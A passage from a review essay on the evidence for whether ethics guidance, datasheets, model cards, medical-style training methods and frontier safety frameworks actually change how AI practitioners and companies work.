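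Information about a dataset might also make people notice a problem, even without a dramatic story. A datasheet describes how a dataset was collected, what it contains and what it is suitable for. It is roughly the equivalent of a model card for data.

Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, examined 37 proposed ways to document AI systems and found that only eight came with any evidence from use in practice. Researchers have also run an experiment on a tool that prompts data scientists to complete model cards, but it provides more evidence about the quality of the documents than about developers' decisions.

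Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 people a realistic but troubling assignment. Eight were students, and most of the others worked with data or machine learning. In the scenario, a chain of jewellery shops wanted software that would find faces in its security footage, and later recognise repeat offenders and predict suspicious behaviour. Participants got 171 photographs as possible training data. Boyd estimated that 71% showed men and 89% showed white people, so a model trained on them would probably work worse for women and for people who are not white.

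Boyd also gave 11 randomly chosen people a datasheet. According to the datasheet, the photographs were mostly of white people and men, and the people in them hadn't necessarily agreed to the photographs' use. Participants had about 25 minutes to explore the material and plan their next steps, and they thought aloud as they worked. Boyd didn't mention ethics until the end of the interview that followed.

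Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical issue while they worked, compared with four of the 12 without one. The result is promising, but if datasheets made no difference, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds. That would have affected both groups, but it may have made people notice more ethical issues than they would at another time.

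The datasheet seems to have worked partly by telling people about the problem and partly by making them curious. One participant read all of it in order, at first joking that much of it didn't matter for the task. After reading that nobody had analysed how the dataset might affect the people in the photographs, the participant said, "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." Ten of the 11 opened the datasheet without encouragement, although three remarked on its length, and an engineer facing a deadline might be less patient with it.

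When Boyd finally asked about ethical or legal issues, all 12 people without a datasheet could name at least one. The only person who never named one had a datasheet but hadn't read it. So most participants already knew enough to see a problem, but many didn't bring it up while concentrating on the technical task. This supports advocates of building guidance into tools, who argue that timing matters as much as knowledge. It also suggests that a colleague could just ask, which would take less work than a datasheet. Boyd warns that people might learn to answer "no" automatically if asked at every meeting, and proposes asking at irregular times instead.

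Participants who noticed a problem didn't always propose a good remedy. One person without a datasheet planned to make the training set more diverse by darkening the skin of white people in the photographs. A person with a datasheet considered the same idea but rejected it because facial features differ as well as skin colour. The four participants who suggested replacing the dataset all had datasheets. These differences hint that datasheets affect decisions, though the plans were for an imaginary client and Boyd had asked every participant about the dataset's limitations.

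### A compulsory ethics method

Some advocates of on-the-job guidance would rather give teams a procedure for working through ethical problems than hope teams notice the problems themselves. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, tried this with RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method from business ethics that doesn't tell users which values to adopt. Users identify an ethical problem, consider possible solutions and their consequences, then choose a solution and defend it.

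Five teams of undergraduates at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland used RESOLVEDD during a ten-week course in which they designed futuristic products. The course required them to use it and to present their ethical reasoning at the end. The researchers then interviewed each team.

Most of the teams' comments were complaints. The teams cared more about making a workable product, finishing on time and beating the other teams. One team called RESOLVEDD a burden and said it remembered the method only after designing something. The same team got more out of ordinary conversations about ethics, then fitted the results into RESOLVEDD to meet the requirement. This looks like small-scale symbolic compliance, because the document described a process the team hadn't really followed.

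Even so, the requirement got the teams to talk about ethics and write down reasons for their choices. One team, worried about how people could misuse its vehicle, changed the design so that each one would be biometrically registered to its owner and nobody else could use it, though the vehicle was only a student's concept. Other teams were less willing to accept responsibility and argued that nobody could hold them accountable for a prototype.

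Vakkuri and Kemell conclude that the mere presence of an ethics method makes developers more responsible, even when they don't want to use it. Their study can't establish this, because every team had to use the method, RESOLVEDD. Students required only to spend an hour discussing misuse might have become just as responsible. Vakkuri and Kemell also conclude that the benefit ends when the method is no longer required. This is likely, since none of the teams wanted to keep using RESOLVEDD, but the study didn't follow the students into later projects.

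If they are right, a company can get unwilling staff to do some reflection by requiring it, but has to keep the requirement in place. This would favour a permanent step in the release process over a single course. The complaints also show that such a step would have to come early enough to affect the design, and that teams would need to be free to hold a proper discussion instead of filling in nine boxes.

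### Group discussion with AI participants

The students at Jyväskylä found discussion more useful than the written method, but small groups need a skilled leader, which makes them expensive to run for thousands of employees. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) built a system that replaces the human leader with an AI facilitator and adds three AI participants. One emphasises care for people whom others overlook, another duties and principles, and the third what is practical.

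The researchers tested it on 45 science and engineering undergraduates in groups of three. The groups imagined designing a smart contact lens that records everything the wearer sees, an idea from the television series *Black Mirror*. In a session of about an hour, each group listed the people the lens could affect, wrote imaginary reviews from those people's points of view, identified the worst problems and proposed solutions. The AI facilitator kept time, decided who spoke next and summarised the ideas.

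Students rated themselves before and after the session on statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions". Their ratings rose by a Cohen's d of 1.43 for awareness of ethical issues and 1.28 for reasoning about consequences. Cohen's d compares the average change with how much scores vary between people, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

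These numbers are large partly because self-ratings are easy to raise, as with the workshops at Meta. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the AI participants from that of discussing ethics at all. One student said just having the chance to discuss ethics raised awareness. The students also rated the AI participants lower than their human classmates on contribution, diversity of views and influence on others. They complained that the AI participants agreed with nearly everything, which is a serious fault in a system meant to expose people to opposing views.

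None of the participants was a practitioner, and they discussed a contact lens from a television programme rather than a product they were building. Nahar and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation of an ethics game for technology teams, which concluded that imaginary cases were unlikely to change real work. Seo and colleagues' system may still be useful as a cheap way to organise discussions, since students said the facilitator kept them on schedule and its summaries helped them keep up. A company could test it more fairly by giving some teams a session led by the AI, others a session led by a person and the rest no session, then having all of them review a real product.

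Results from students may not carry over to working developers. In McNamara and colleagues' study, about 19% of the students would have built the test-evading software, compared with 40% of the professionals. More of the students knew about the Volkswagen scandal, which may explain some of the difference, but experience at work may also make people more willing to do what an employer wants. Vakkuri and Kemell defend their use of students by citing research that found only small differences between students and professionals in software engineering. That finding may hold for technical tasks but, judging by McNamara and colleagues' counts, not for ethical decisions.

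### The highest level these studies reached

The results fall on different levels of adoption, from being aware of guidance to producing a better outcome.

| Study | Who took part | Random comparison? | Main result | Level it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara and colleagues | 105 professionals, 63 students | Yes | No detectable effect on choices in imaginary cases | Deciding differently, but only in stated intentions |
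| Boyd | 23 people, eight of them students | Yes | More people with a datasheet raised an ethical issue, but the gap could be luck | Awareness |
| Nahar and colleagues, main session | 29 practitioners | Yes, between two kinds of story | More time spent and more kinds of harm listed | Awareness, and some skill in applying an assessment |
| Nahar and colleagues, follow-up | Nine of the 29 | Too few replies to compare | Six people reported changes at work | Deciding differently, by their own account |
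| Vakkuri and Kemell | Five student teams | No | Teams used the method while they had to | Use, with one reported change to a design |
| Seo and colleagues | 45 students | No | Higher self-ratings | Awareness, by their own account |

None of these studies showed an effect beyond changed decisions, and the only evidence of that effect among practitioners is unchecked reports from six people. None of the researchers measured whether a product became safer or fairer. The best-supported positive result is that stories about surprising harms lead practitioners to spend longer looking for problems and list more kinds of them.

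McNamara and colleagues measured choices, while Nahar and colleagues measured attention and ideas, so their results together don't show that stories work and codes of ethics don't. People who read the ACM code might also have listed more harms if asked, and people who read sticky stories might have answered the 11 scenarios the same way as everyone else. Comparing stories with codes would require testing both on the same task.

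That task should produce something a researcher can inspect. For example, a researcher could hire developers to build a small system that ranks job applications, and give them training data with an obvious bias against women. Before the work starts, the researcher would randomly assign a third of the developers to read a code of ethics, a third to read a sticky story about the system, and a third to read neither. The researcher would then check whether each developer corrected the bias, warned the client or simply delivered a biased system.

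If 30% of developers would deal with the bias without prompting, and a good story would raise this to 50%, the researcher would need about 95 people in each group, or 285 in all, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Paying them $100 an hour for three hours' work would cost about $86,000, roughly an eighth of the grant that funded most of Arkose's calls.

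## What trials in medicine and security show about changing working professionals

Medical researchers have run hundreds of randomised trials on how to get qualified professionals to follow new guidance. All the trials in *Identifying behaviour change techniques in 287 randomized controlled trials* (Crawshaw, Meyer and colleagues, 2023) tested the same method. Researchers have run hardly any such trials on AI practitioners.

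Family doctors face some of the same obstacles as AI practitioners. Officials wrote much of the guidance for doctors after they had finished their training, and those with full waiting rooms have little time to read it. Security researchers have tested security training on tens of thousands of ordinary employees, most of whom did not volunteer.

### Five methods and their measured effects

Most of the medical trials measure how often professionals follow a guideline. If doctors follow it in 50 out of 100 cases without help and in 55 with help, the gain is five percentage points. The gains in this table come from reviews by Cochrane, an international network that pools the results of medical trials. The definitions mostly follow *Promoting professional behaviour change in healthcare* (Johnson and May, 2015).

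| Method | What happens | Nearest counterpart in AI | Median gain (points) | Middle half of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed materials | Someone sends professionals a guideline, article or leaflet | A published set of AI principles | 4 | 1 to 9 |
| Educational meetings | Professionals attend a lecture, course or workshop | A responsible-AI workshop | 4 | 0.3 to 13 |
| Educational visits | A trained person meets them at their workplace | Arkose's calls | 5.6 | 3 to 9 |
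| Respected colleagues | People whose judgement their colleagues trust teach and encourage them | A champion in a product team | 10.8 | 3.5 to 14.6 |
| Audit and feedback | Someone measures their work against a standard and shows them the result | A report on how often a data scientist tests her models | 2.7 | 0 to 8.6 |

Just sending out guidance seems to do some good. Cochrane's *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health* covers 84 studies, 32 of them randomised, but half of the randomised studies had a risk of bias in how researchers formed the groups.

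Meetings did about as well at the median. Cochrane's *Continuing education meetings and workshops* covers 215 trials with more than 28,000 professionals. The average gain was 6.8 points, well above the median, so some meetings probably did much better than most. Simple behaviours changed more than complicated ones, and professionals took up new practices more readily than they dropped old ones. Lectures were associated with larger gains than interactive teaching, although the AI educators whom Madaio and colleagues interviewed favoured small groups with a live instructor. Only a few trials compared lectures and interactive teaching directly, and their results are too uncertain to show which works better.

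Educational visits had the most consistent effects, especially on prescribing, where the middle half of results ranged from 3 to 6.5 points. However, Cochrane's *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients* includes only trials published by 2007.

Respected colleagues produced the largest gain, according to Cochrane's *Are local opinion leaders effective in promoting best practice of healthcare professionals*, a review of 24 trials. In most of the trials, researchers asked staff to name colleagues whose advice they trusted, then recruited those people to teach the others. Companies usually rely on volunteers or appoint a responsible-AI champion, and colleagues might not have chosen the same person. Cochrane couldn't tell whether the selection method matters.

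The estimated effect of audit and feedback has fallen as more trials have been done. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science* reports an estimate of 7 points in 2003, based on 47 trials. A later review of 140 trials put it at 4.3 points, with the middle half of results between 0.5 and 16. Khan, Alderson and colleagues (2020) still relied on that review in *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods*. The current Cochrane review, *Audit and feedback*, covers 292 trials and gives 2.7 points, though its average, which gives larger trials more weight, is 6.2. One possible reason for the fall is that comparison groups now get more help. Crawshaw and colleagues found that 45% of these groups received something meant to change behaviour, such as a guideline.

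These figures give a realistic idea of the size of the gains, but they don't reliably rank the methods. The reviews cover different periods, tasks and starting levels, and their ranges overlap heavily, so leaflets aren't necessarily better than feedback just because their figure is higher (4 against 2.7). In *Achieving change in primary care*, Lau, Stevenson and colleagues (2015) looked across 91 reviews and found that single methods aimed at professionals typically produced gains of 2 to 9 points. They found little evidence on changing organisations, so the medical research doesn't show whether it is better to train people or to change their workplace.

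Combining methods may help. Lau and colleagues found no consistent advantage, but Raudasoja, Parpia and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care*, reached a more hopeful conclusion about tests and treatments that do patients little good. Education with feedback cut their use by about 23%, compared with about 10% for education alone and 13% for feedback alone, and either of the two smaller cuts could be due to chance. If doctors order a needless scan for 40 in every 100 patients, a 23% cut brings that down to about 31. Programmes that informed patients as well as doctors cut use by 30% or more, but the evidence for them is weaker.

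Meetings improved what professionals did by a median of 4 points, but improved patients' outcomes by only 0.1. An AI company could similarly get its teams to run many more safety tests without making its products noticeably safer.

### When feedback works better

Feedback had larger effects in some trials than in others, and Cochrane looked for what the more successful ones had in common. Professionals improved more when:

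- they had started from a low level;
- the feedback was about their own work, not their whole team's;
- it compared them with the best performers or a benchmark, since comparison with the average made no clear difference;
- it involved a colleague they already knew;
- it included conversation as well as written results;
- it came with a plan for what to do next.

For a data scientist, this might mean a short meeting with an experienced colleague every few months. The colleague could show her that she had tested three of her last ten models for gaps between groups, while the most careful tenth of her colleagues had tested nine of their last ten. They would then agree on which model she would test next and when. A quarterly email to her whole department about "progress on responsible AI" would meet almost none of these conditions.

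The older review found that feedback works better when people get it more than once, but the current one linked repetition to smaller effects. People may stop paying attention, or researchers may repeat feedback when a habit is especially hard to change. The evidence for all these conditions comes mainly from comparing different trials, so they are reasonable guesses about what to try, not established rules.

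AI companies could give feedback faster than hospitals do. When Khan and colleagues examined 14 reports from Britain's national clinical audits in 2019, none contained performance data less than six months old. A company's release software can record whether a team ran a test that morning. But several people usually share the work on a release, so it is harder to give each of them feedback on their own decisions.

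### Visits to family doctors in Lisbon

Even well-run visits can fail. In *Effectiveness of educational outreach visits compared with usual guideline dissemination*, Pinto, Heleno and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 38 family practices in the Lisbon region, with 239 doctors, to two groups. Doctors in the comparison group could read three prescribing guidelines on the health authority's website, as usual. Those in the other group were also due three visits of 15 to 20 minutes, one for each guideline. The visitor, usually another doctor, asked them how they prescribed, explained the evidence, answered objections and encouraged them to commit to a change.

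One guideline recommended omeprazole, a stomach-acid drug that works as well as similar drugs and costs less. Eighteen months after the visits, it made up 46.3% of the relevant prescriptions in the visited group and 47.2% in the comparison group. Another guideline discouraged a type of painkiller called COX-2 inhibitors for most patients. These drugs made up 12.1% of the relevant prescriptions in the visited group and 13.1% in the comparison group, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The researchers found no clear effect after one or six months either, and the visits saved no money.

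Poor delivery doesn't explain this. The visitors completed 322 of the 360 planned visits and reported covering all the material in nearly all of them. If Pinto and colleagues had judged the programme by attendance and the visitors' reports, they would have called it a success.

They suggest that the doctors who took part were already following the guidelines fairly closely. Most of the 233 practices they approached didn't reply, declined or had too few willing doctors. This explanation fits the painkillers better than omeprazole, which made up less than half of the relevant prescriptions at the start, leaving plenty of room for improvement. Hospital specialists may also have chosen some patients' drugs, and family doctors may have been reluctant to overrule them. An engineer whose manager sets her tasks is in a similar position, even if a call convinces her.

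The researchers designed the trial to detect a gain of five points, so it could have missed a gain of one or two. It is also only one trial, and visits have worked in many others. But its result is a good reason to measure what people do after a visit or a call, and to keep measuring for more than a few weeks.

### Phishing training

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations and immediately give anyone who clicks a short lesson. This should be a good time to teach, because the person has just made the mistake.

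*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports an eight-month trial of this method in 2023 with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Four randomly assigned groups got different kinds of lesson when they clicked, and a fifth saw only an error page. The four trained groups' average click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the fifth group's.

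The wording of the email mattered far more than training. Fewer than 2% of staff fell for a message about their Outlook password, but 31% fell for one about a change to the holiday policy, and training barely changed that figure. The organisation's compulsory annual security course didn't seem to help either. Staff who had completed it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before.

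One reason is that most people got very little training. Only staff who clicked on an email saw a lesson, about 10% of them in a typical exercise, and more than half of the lessons lasted less than ten seconds. The trial therefore shows the effect of such programmes as employers run them, not the effect a lesson could have on someone who studied it. Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish lessons may be more careful anyway.

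Other large workplace studies are no more encouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. The lessons didn't make staff more resistant to phishing and may have made them less so, whereas warnings attached to suspicious emails worked well. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a slight benefit from training, but Ho and colleagues point out that staff did just as well after an email that only warned them of the consequences of clicking. The lessons may have worked mainly as reminders. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) drew that conclusion from a study of 12,511 people at an American financial technology firm.

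Training might even do harm by making people overconfident. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed records of 19,341 university employees over 17 rounds of fake emails. They estimated that clicking and then seeing a lesson made someone between 1.4 and 7.1 points more likely to click the next time, after allowing for some people's general tendency to click more. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the researchers couldn't compare them with people who clicked and saw none. The increase seemed to depend on the lesson's design. It largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails, and grew slightly when the page pointed out the warning signs in the email they had just received.

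These results suggest that AI companies would do better to warn staff while they are making a decision than to teach them after a mistake. For example, if nobody has tested a model for bias, release software could alert the team while there is still time to postpone the launch.

### Asking developers to write secure code

An explicit request can change what professionals do more than a lesson does. In *If You Want, I Can Store the Encrypted Password*, Naiakshina and colleagues (2019) hired freelance developers to write a website's user registration code and asked only some of them to store passwords securely. Like the students in the team's earlier experiments, the developers generally didn't do so unless asked. Some of those who tried used outdated methods.

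This study is closer to AI practitioners' work than those on prescribing or email, because the researchers could inspect real code. Its result resembles Andročec's finding that coding agents write safer software when a prompt lists specific security measures. But the request came from a paying client, so the study is better evidence for putting safety in a product's requirements than for courses or calls. The study also concerned a problem with a well-known solution.

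### How far developers resemble doctors

The comparison holds best for how busy people respond to guidance they didn't ask for. Doctors, hospital staff and AI practitioners can all attend a session, agree with it and carry on as before. The people who volunteer for help may also need it least, both in Lisbon and in AI safety courses.

The comparison between doctors and AI developers is weaker in other respects, and most of the differences suggest that AI developers would be harder to change. Doctors usually have an agreed standard. For example, the Portuguese health authority could tell them to prefer omeprazole, but AI teams seldom have a rule that specific.

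Doctors' decisions are also easy to count. About half of the feedback trials that Crawshaw and colleagues examined targeted prescribing, and the researchers in Lisbon could use pharmacy data on thousands of prescriptions without asking the doctors anything. An AI team, by contrast, may launch only a few products a year, and someone has to judge whether each safety test was serious.

Doctors also have more authority than data scientists. A family doctor can usually change a prescription herself, while a data scientist often needs her manager's approval to delay a launch. Unlike the data scientist, the doctor also has a licence to protect.

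Phishing training avoids some of these problems, since clicks are easy to count and nobody needs permission not to click, but the gains were still tiny. Reminders and discussion have more chance to work when a team is deciding whether to test a model, because the team has weeks to decide, while clicking on an email is a quick reaction.

Some differences between the fields favour efforts to change AI practice. If few AI teams run a particular test, they have more room to improve than doctors who already follow most guidelines. A small gain could also matter more, because one team's decision can affect millions of users.

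### How large a decisive trial would need to be

A trial with about 95 developers in each group can detect only a large effect, and the medical results suggest that most messages and training have a small one. Suppose that 20% of product teams run a certain safety test before launch, and that a training programme would raise this to 25%. The number of teams needed in each group is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

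Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.20 and 0.25. Setting z₁ to 1.96 means the trial has at most a 5% chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, which is called 80% power.

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75] ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The trial would therefore need about 2,180 teams in all, whereas the experiment with stories about surprising harms had 29 people. The number of teams needed rises steeply as the effect gets smaller, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. This table uses the median gains from medicine.

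| Rise in teams that run the test | Comparable medical result | Teams needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 22.7% | Audit and feedback | About 3,610 |
| 20% to 25% | Between meetings and educational visits | About 1,090 |
| 20% to 30.8% | Respected colleagues | About 250 |

These figures hold only if each team decides independently. But teams at the same company share managers, deadlines and release rules, so a second team from that company adds less information than a team from a new one. If researchers assign whole companies to training or no training, they have to multiply the number of teams by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of teams per company and ρ measures how alike those teams' decisions are. ρ ranges from 0, when teams in the same company are no more alike than any others, to 1, when they all make the same decision and each company counts as a single team.

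In the Lisbon trial, ρ was 0.305 for omeprazole. At that value, with six teams per company, the multiplier is about 2.5, so the trial of AI teams would need about 2,750 teams from 460 companies in each group. If ρ were only 0.05, about 1,360 teams from 230 companies would be enough. Nobody knows the right value for AI teams, and even in Lisbon the painkiller prescriptions showed no clear similarity within practices. If ρ were 0.305, the trial would need more than 330 companies in each group no matter how many teams each one provided.

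There are far fewer frontier labs than that. A more practical trial would randomly assign individual teams within several large companies, so that each company's habits affected both groups equally. About 1,090 teams in each group would be enough, provided the trained teams didn't share what they learned with the untrained ones. Pinto and colleagues assigned whole practices partly because they expected doctors in the same practice to talk to each other. If the untrained teams picked up a quarter of the benefit from colleagues, their rate would rise to 21.25%, and the trial would need nearly 2,000 teams in each group.

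The researchers should take their results from the company's release records, not from a questionnaire, and include teams that wouldn't have volunteered. They should also count how often a test leads a team to change its product, which would happen less often than running a test. If one test in five led to a change, the training would raise the share of teams that changed a product from 4% to 5%, and detecting that difference would take about 6,700 teams in each group.

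## Whether published adoption means changed practice

Trials with thousands of teams are expensive, but anyone can count the documents that companies publish. Researchers have asked AI developers to publish model cards since 2018, and outside evaluators have asked frontier labs to publish safety frameworks since 2023. Many developers now publish such documents, but people who rely on organisations, law and standards also need to know whether the work changed, for example whether a team ran a test it would otherwise have skipped or held back a model it would otherwise have released.

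### The proposal for model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page document. Eight of the nine researchers worked at Google. The group worried that developers kept discovering serious faults only after people had started using a model. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and her colleagues later showed that such systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned women.

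Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results for each group of people and for combinations of groups. To explain why, they cited a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries and the Black people were men in its factories, so Black women got neither kind of job.

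The proposed card has nine sections. The right-hand column shows what a developer might write for software that ranks job applications.

| Section | Example |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, which version this is and whom to contact |
| Intended use | Ranking applications for office jobs, but not choosing whom to dismiss |
| Factors | The applicant's sex, age, ethnicity and first language may affect accuracy |
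| Metrics | The share of qualified applicants it shortlists, and why the team chose this measure |
| Evaluation data | Where the test applications came from |
| Training data | Which employers' past hiring decisions the model learned from |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations, such as women over 50 |
| Ethical considerations | The risk of repeating past discrimination, and what the team did about it |
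| Caveats and recommendations | Nobody has tested the model on applications from school leavers |

The model card was meant to change developers' work as well as describe it, since a data scientist can't honestly complete the seventh section without running a fairness test. But Mitchell and colleagues also let developers adapt the sections, accepted that some couldn't describe their training data, and didn't ask companies to reveal trade secrets. These concessions made the card easier to adopt, but they also made it easier for developers to leave much of it blank.

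### What developers write on the cards

Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, adopted "Model Card" as its label for the description file that comes with each model, and it publishes advice on how to write a good one. But when Bhat, Coursey and colleagues studied the site for *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023), Hugging Face didn't check what the file contained, so a developer could upload two sentences and have them labelled a model card.

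Bhat and colleagues checked 132 documents against 22 yes-or-no questions based on the original proposal. Fifty came from popular models on Hugging Face, 24 from GitHub projects that had chosen to use model cards, and 28 from companies. The other 30, used for comparison, were ordinary GitHub descriptions that didn't mention model cards.

For 18 of the 22 questions, fewer than half of the documents contained an answer. Only 32% mentioned uses the model wasn't suitable for, and 35% discussed bias or ethics. Fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem, and fewer than 10% gave measurements to support their claims about one.

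On average, the Hugging Face cards contained about as much as the descriptions that never mentioned model cards. Only one of the 50 discussed ethics or bias, and Hugging Face's own staff had written at least four for the models' creators. Labelling a web page a model card therefore seems to have achieved very little. Companies and the GitHub projects that had chosen the format usually wrote fuller cards, though their developers may have been more careful to begin with.

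The audit was lenient in counting any relevant sentence as a "yes", however vague. One company wrote only that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, a remedy that often fails. But the audit was strict about linked documents, which it mostly ignored, even though 45 of the 132 documents linked to an academic paper without summarising it. *ES-Trace* (2026) followed such links for models that write code and recovered some information missing from the cards. The carbon emissions field was blank in all 26 cards it covers, but the technical papers gave more information about environmental effects. Developers rarely write some information down anywhere, so following links couldn't recover it.

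Companies may also keep fuller records than they publish, which is why Winecoff and Bogen distinguish documentation from transparency. A team with an empty public model card may still have run tests, and even a long card doesn't prove that the tests affected the model.

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale in *What's documented in AI?*. In October 2022, 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face had a card. That is 43%, although Liang and colleagues also report 44.2%. The models with cards accounted for about 90% of downloads. Of the cards, 74% described how the developer had trained the model, but only 17% had a section on its limitations and 15% had one on its performance. The share with a training section was rising over time, while the shares with limitations and performance sections were falling.

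Only 2% of the model cards had a section on environmental impact, and software had written about 85% of those sections. Two model-building tools measured carbon emissions and added a standard sentence to the card automatically. The information may well be useful, but a section written this way shows only that the developer used one of these tools, not that anyone considered the model's emissions.

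The newest figures look better, but they cover only popular models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (trained models that anyone can download and run) on Hugging Face in January 2026. It found that 498 had a card and 376 (75%) had fields specifically about safety. Popular models already had fuller cards in 2022, when 39% of the 100 most-downloaded models had a section on limitations, more than twice the share for all cards. Chae and colleagues also searched for keywords, so a card could count as covering a subject that it barely mentioned. Many safety sections said only that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing a test or a known failure.

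Samples that include obscure models suggest less progress. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which 18% of developers gave any information about bias, and *ES-Trace* cites a study of more than 60,000 cards in which 16.8% had a section on ethics. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 cards and found that over 90% described the model's design and performance measures, but only about 20% covered interpretability, or how well people can understand why the model gives a particular answer.

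Some well-known commercial products have no public card. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) checks 14 image and video generators for information about child sexual abuse material. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card, and only OpenAI's Sora models had cards with sections on child safety. The companies without a card may still have safeguards, but customers can't tell from their documents.

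### Do better cards make a difference?

Better documentation might at least bring a developer more users. To test this, one of Liang's co-authors, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had short ones or none. Each card took about 40 minutes. The researchers compared these models' downloads with those of 92 similar models over the three weeks before and after the new cards appeared.

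Downloads of the first 26 models rose by about 2%, as did those of the comparison group. Downloads of the other 16 rose by 29%, while the comparison group's hardly changed. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the first batch, but with so few models the second result could also be due to chance. Chae and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's downloads and how much governance information its card contained, though all their models were already popular. More downloads are also an odd measure of success, because a good card should discourage some people from using a model, such as an employer who learns that nobody has tested it on applicants like hers.

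Bhat and colleagues built DocML, a panel beside a data scientist's coding notebook, to help people write model cards. The panel lists the sections of a card, explains what belongs in each and links to good examples. It also connects each section to the relevant code and warns the user about empty sections when she exports the card.

Sixteen people tested DocML. All had built and shared models before, and all learned about model cards at the start. The researchers randomly gave eight of them DocML. Everyone then spent about 20 minutes choosing a model and improving its poor documentation, and another 20 building a new model and updating the card. Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, such as a note that the model used race as an input, and none of the other eight did. If DocML made no difference, all three would still have been in the DocML group about one time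 in ten.

DocML users were no better at making the card accurate. The researchers had planted three inconsistencies between the card and the code, and almost everyone in both groups corrected just one. The notes on race warned the model's users but didn't amount to a changed decision. Bhat and colleagues acknowledged that a short session in which everyone had just heard about model cards couldn't show how such prompts work in daily use.

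### How safety frameworks spread

Frontier safety frameworks went from a proposal to a legal requirement in about two years. METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that labs make if-then commitments before their models became dangerous. Anthropic worked with METR and published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

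That same month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), they agreed to test their models for severe risks and put the necessary safeguards in place. They also promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

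Legislators then built on the safety frameworks that companies had written. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for a safety framework from developers of the most capable models. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, made frameworks compulsory for large frontier developers, and New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

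The idea was easy to adopt mainly because it required little at the start. A lab could promise stronger safeguards for a future, more dangerous model without changing anything immediately. It also chose its own thresholds and could postpone the hardest parts. Anthropic (2026) has explained that it deliberately left the safeguards for its highest danger levels largely undefined because it didn't yet know what they should be.

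Later adopters had examples to copy. METR's *Published company policies* offers labs sample frameworks and a conversation with METR's staff. Anthropic hoped for a "race to the top", in which each lab would want to look at least as careful as its competitors. Legislators also found it easier to require something the largest companies already had.

Outsiders learn little about a company from a framework that is easy to publish. Companies' frameworks can also contain very different promises. METR has pointed out that xAI and Magic, an AI coding company, rely heavily on benchmark scores, unlike most other companies with frameworks.

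One Chinese company, Zhipu, was among the 16 in Seoul, but none of the 12 companies that had published frameworks by the end of 2025 was Chinese. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published one in 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. This matters because developers everywhere build on Chinese models. Alibaba's Qwen family made up 19% of the popular models that Chae and colleagues examined, and its model cards contained relatively few safety terms. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the cards don't mention it, and the models' licences permit almost any use. Chae and colleagues doubt that a court would enforce a policy in those circumstances.

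### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's policy is the oldest, so it has had the most time to affect the company's work. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until the company's safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

The policy seems to have had at least one real effect. It required a set of protections called ASL-3 once a model might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic activated these protections in May 2025. They include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop them.

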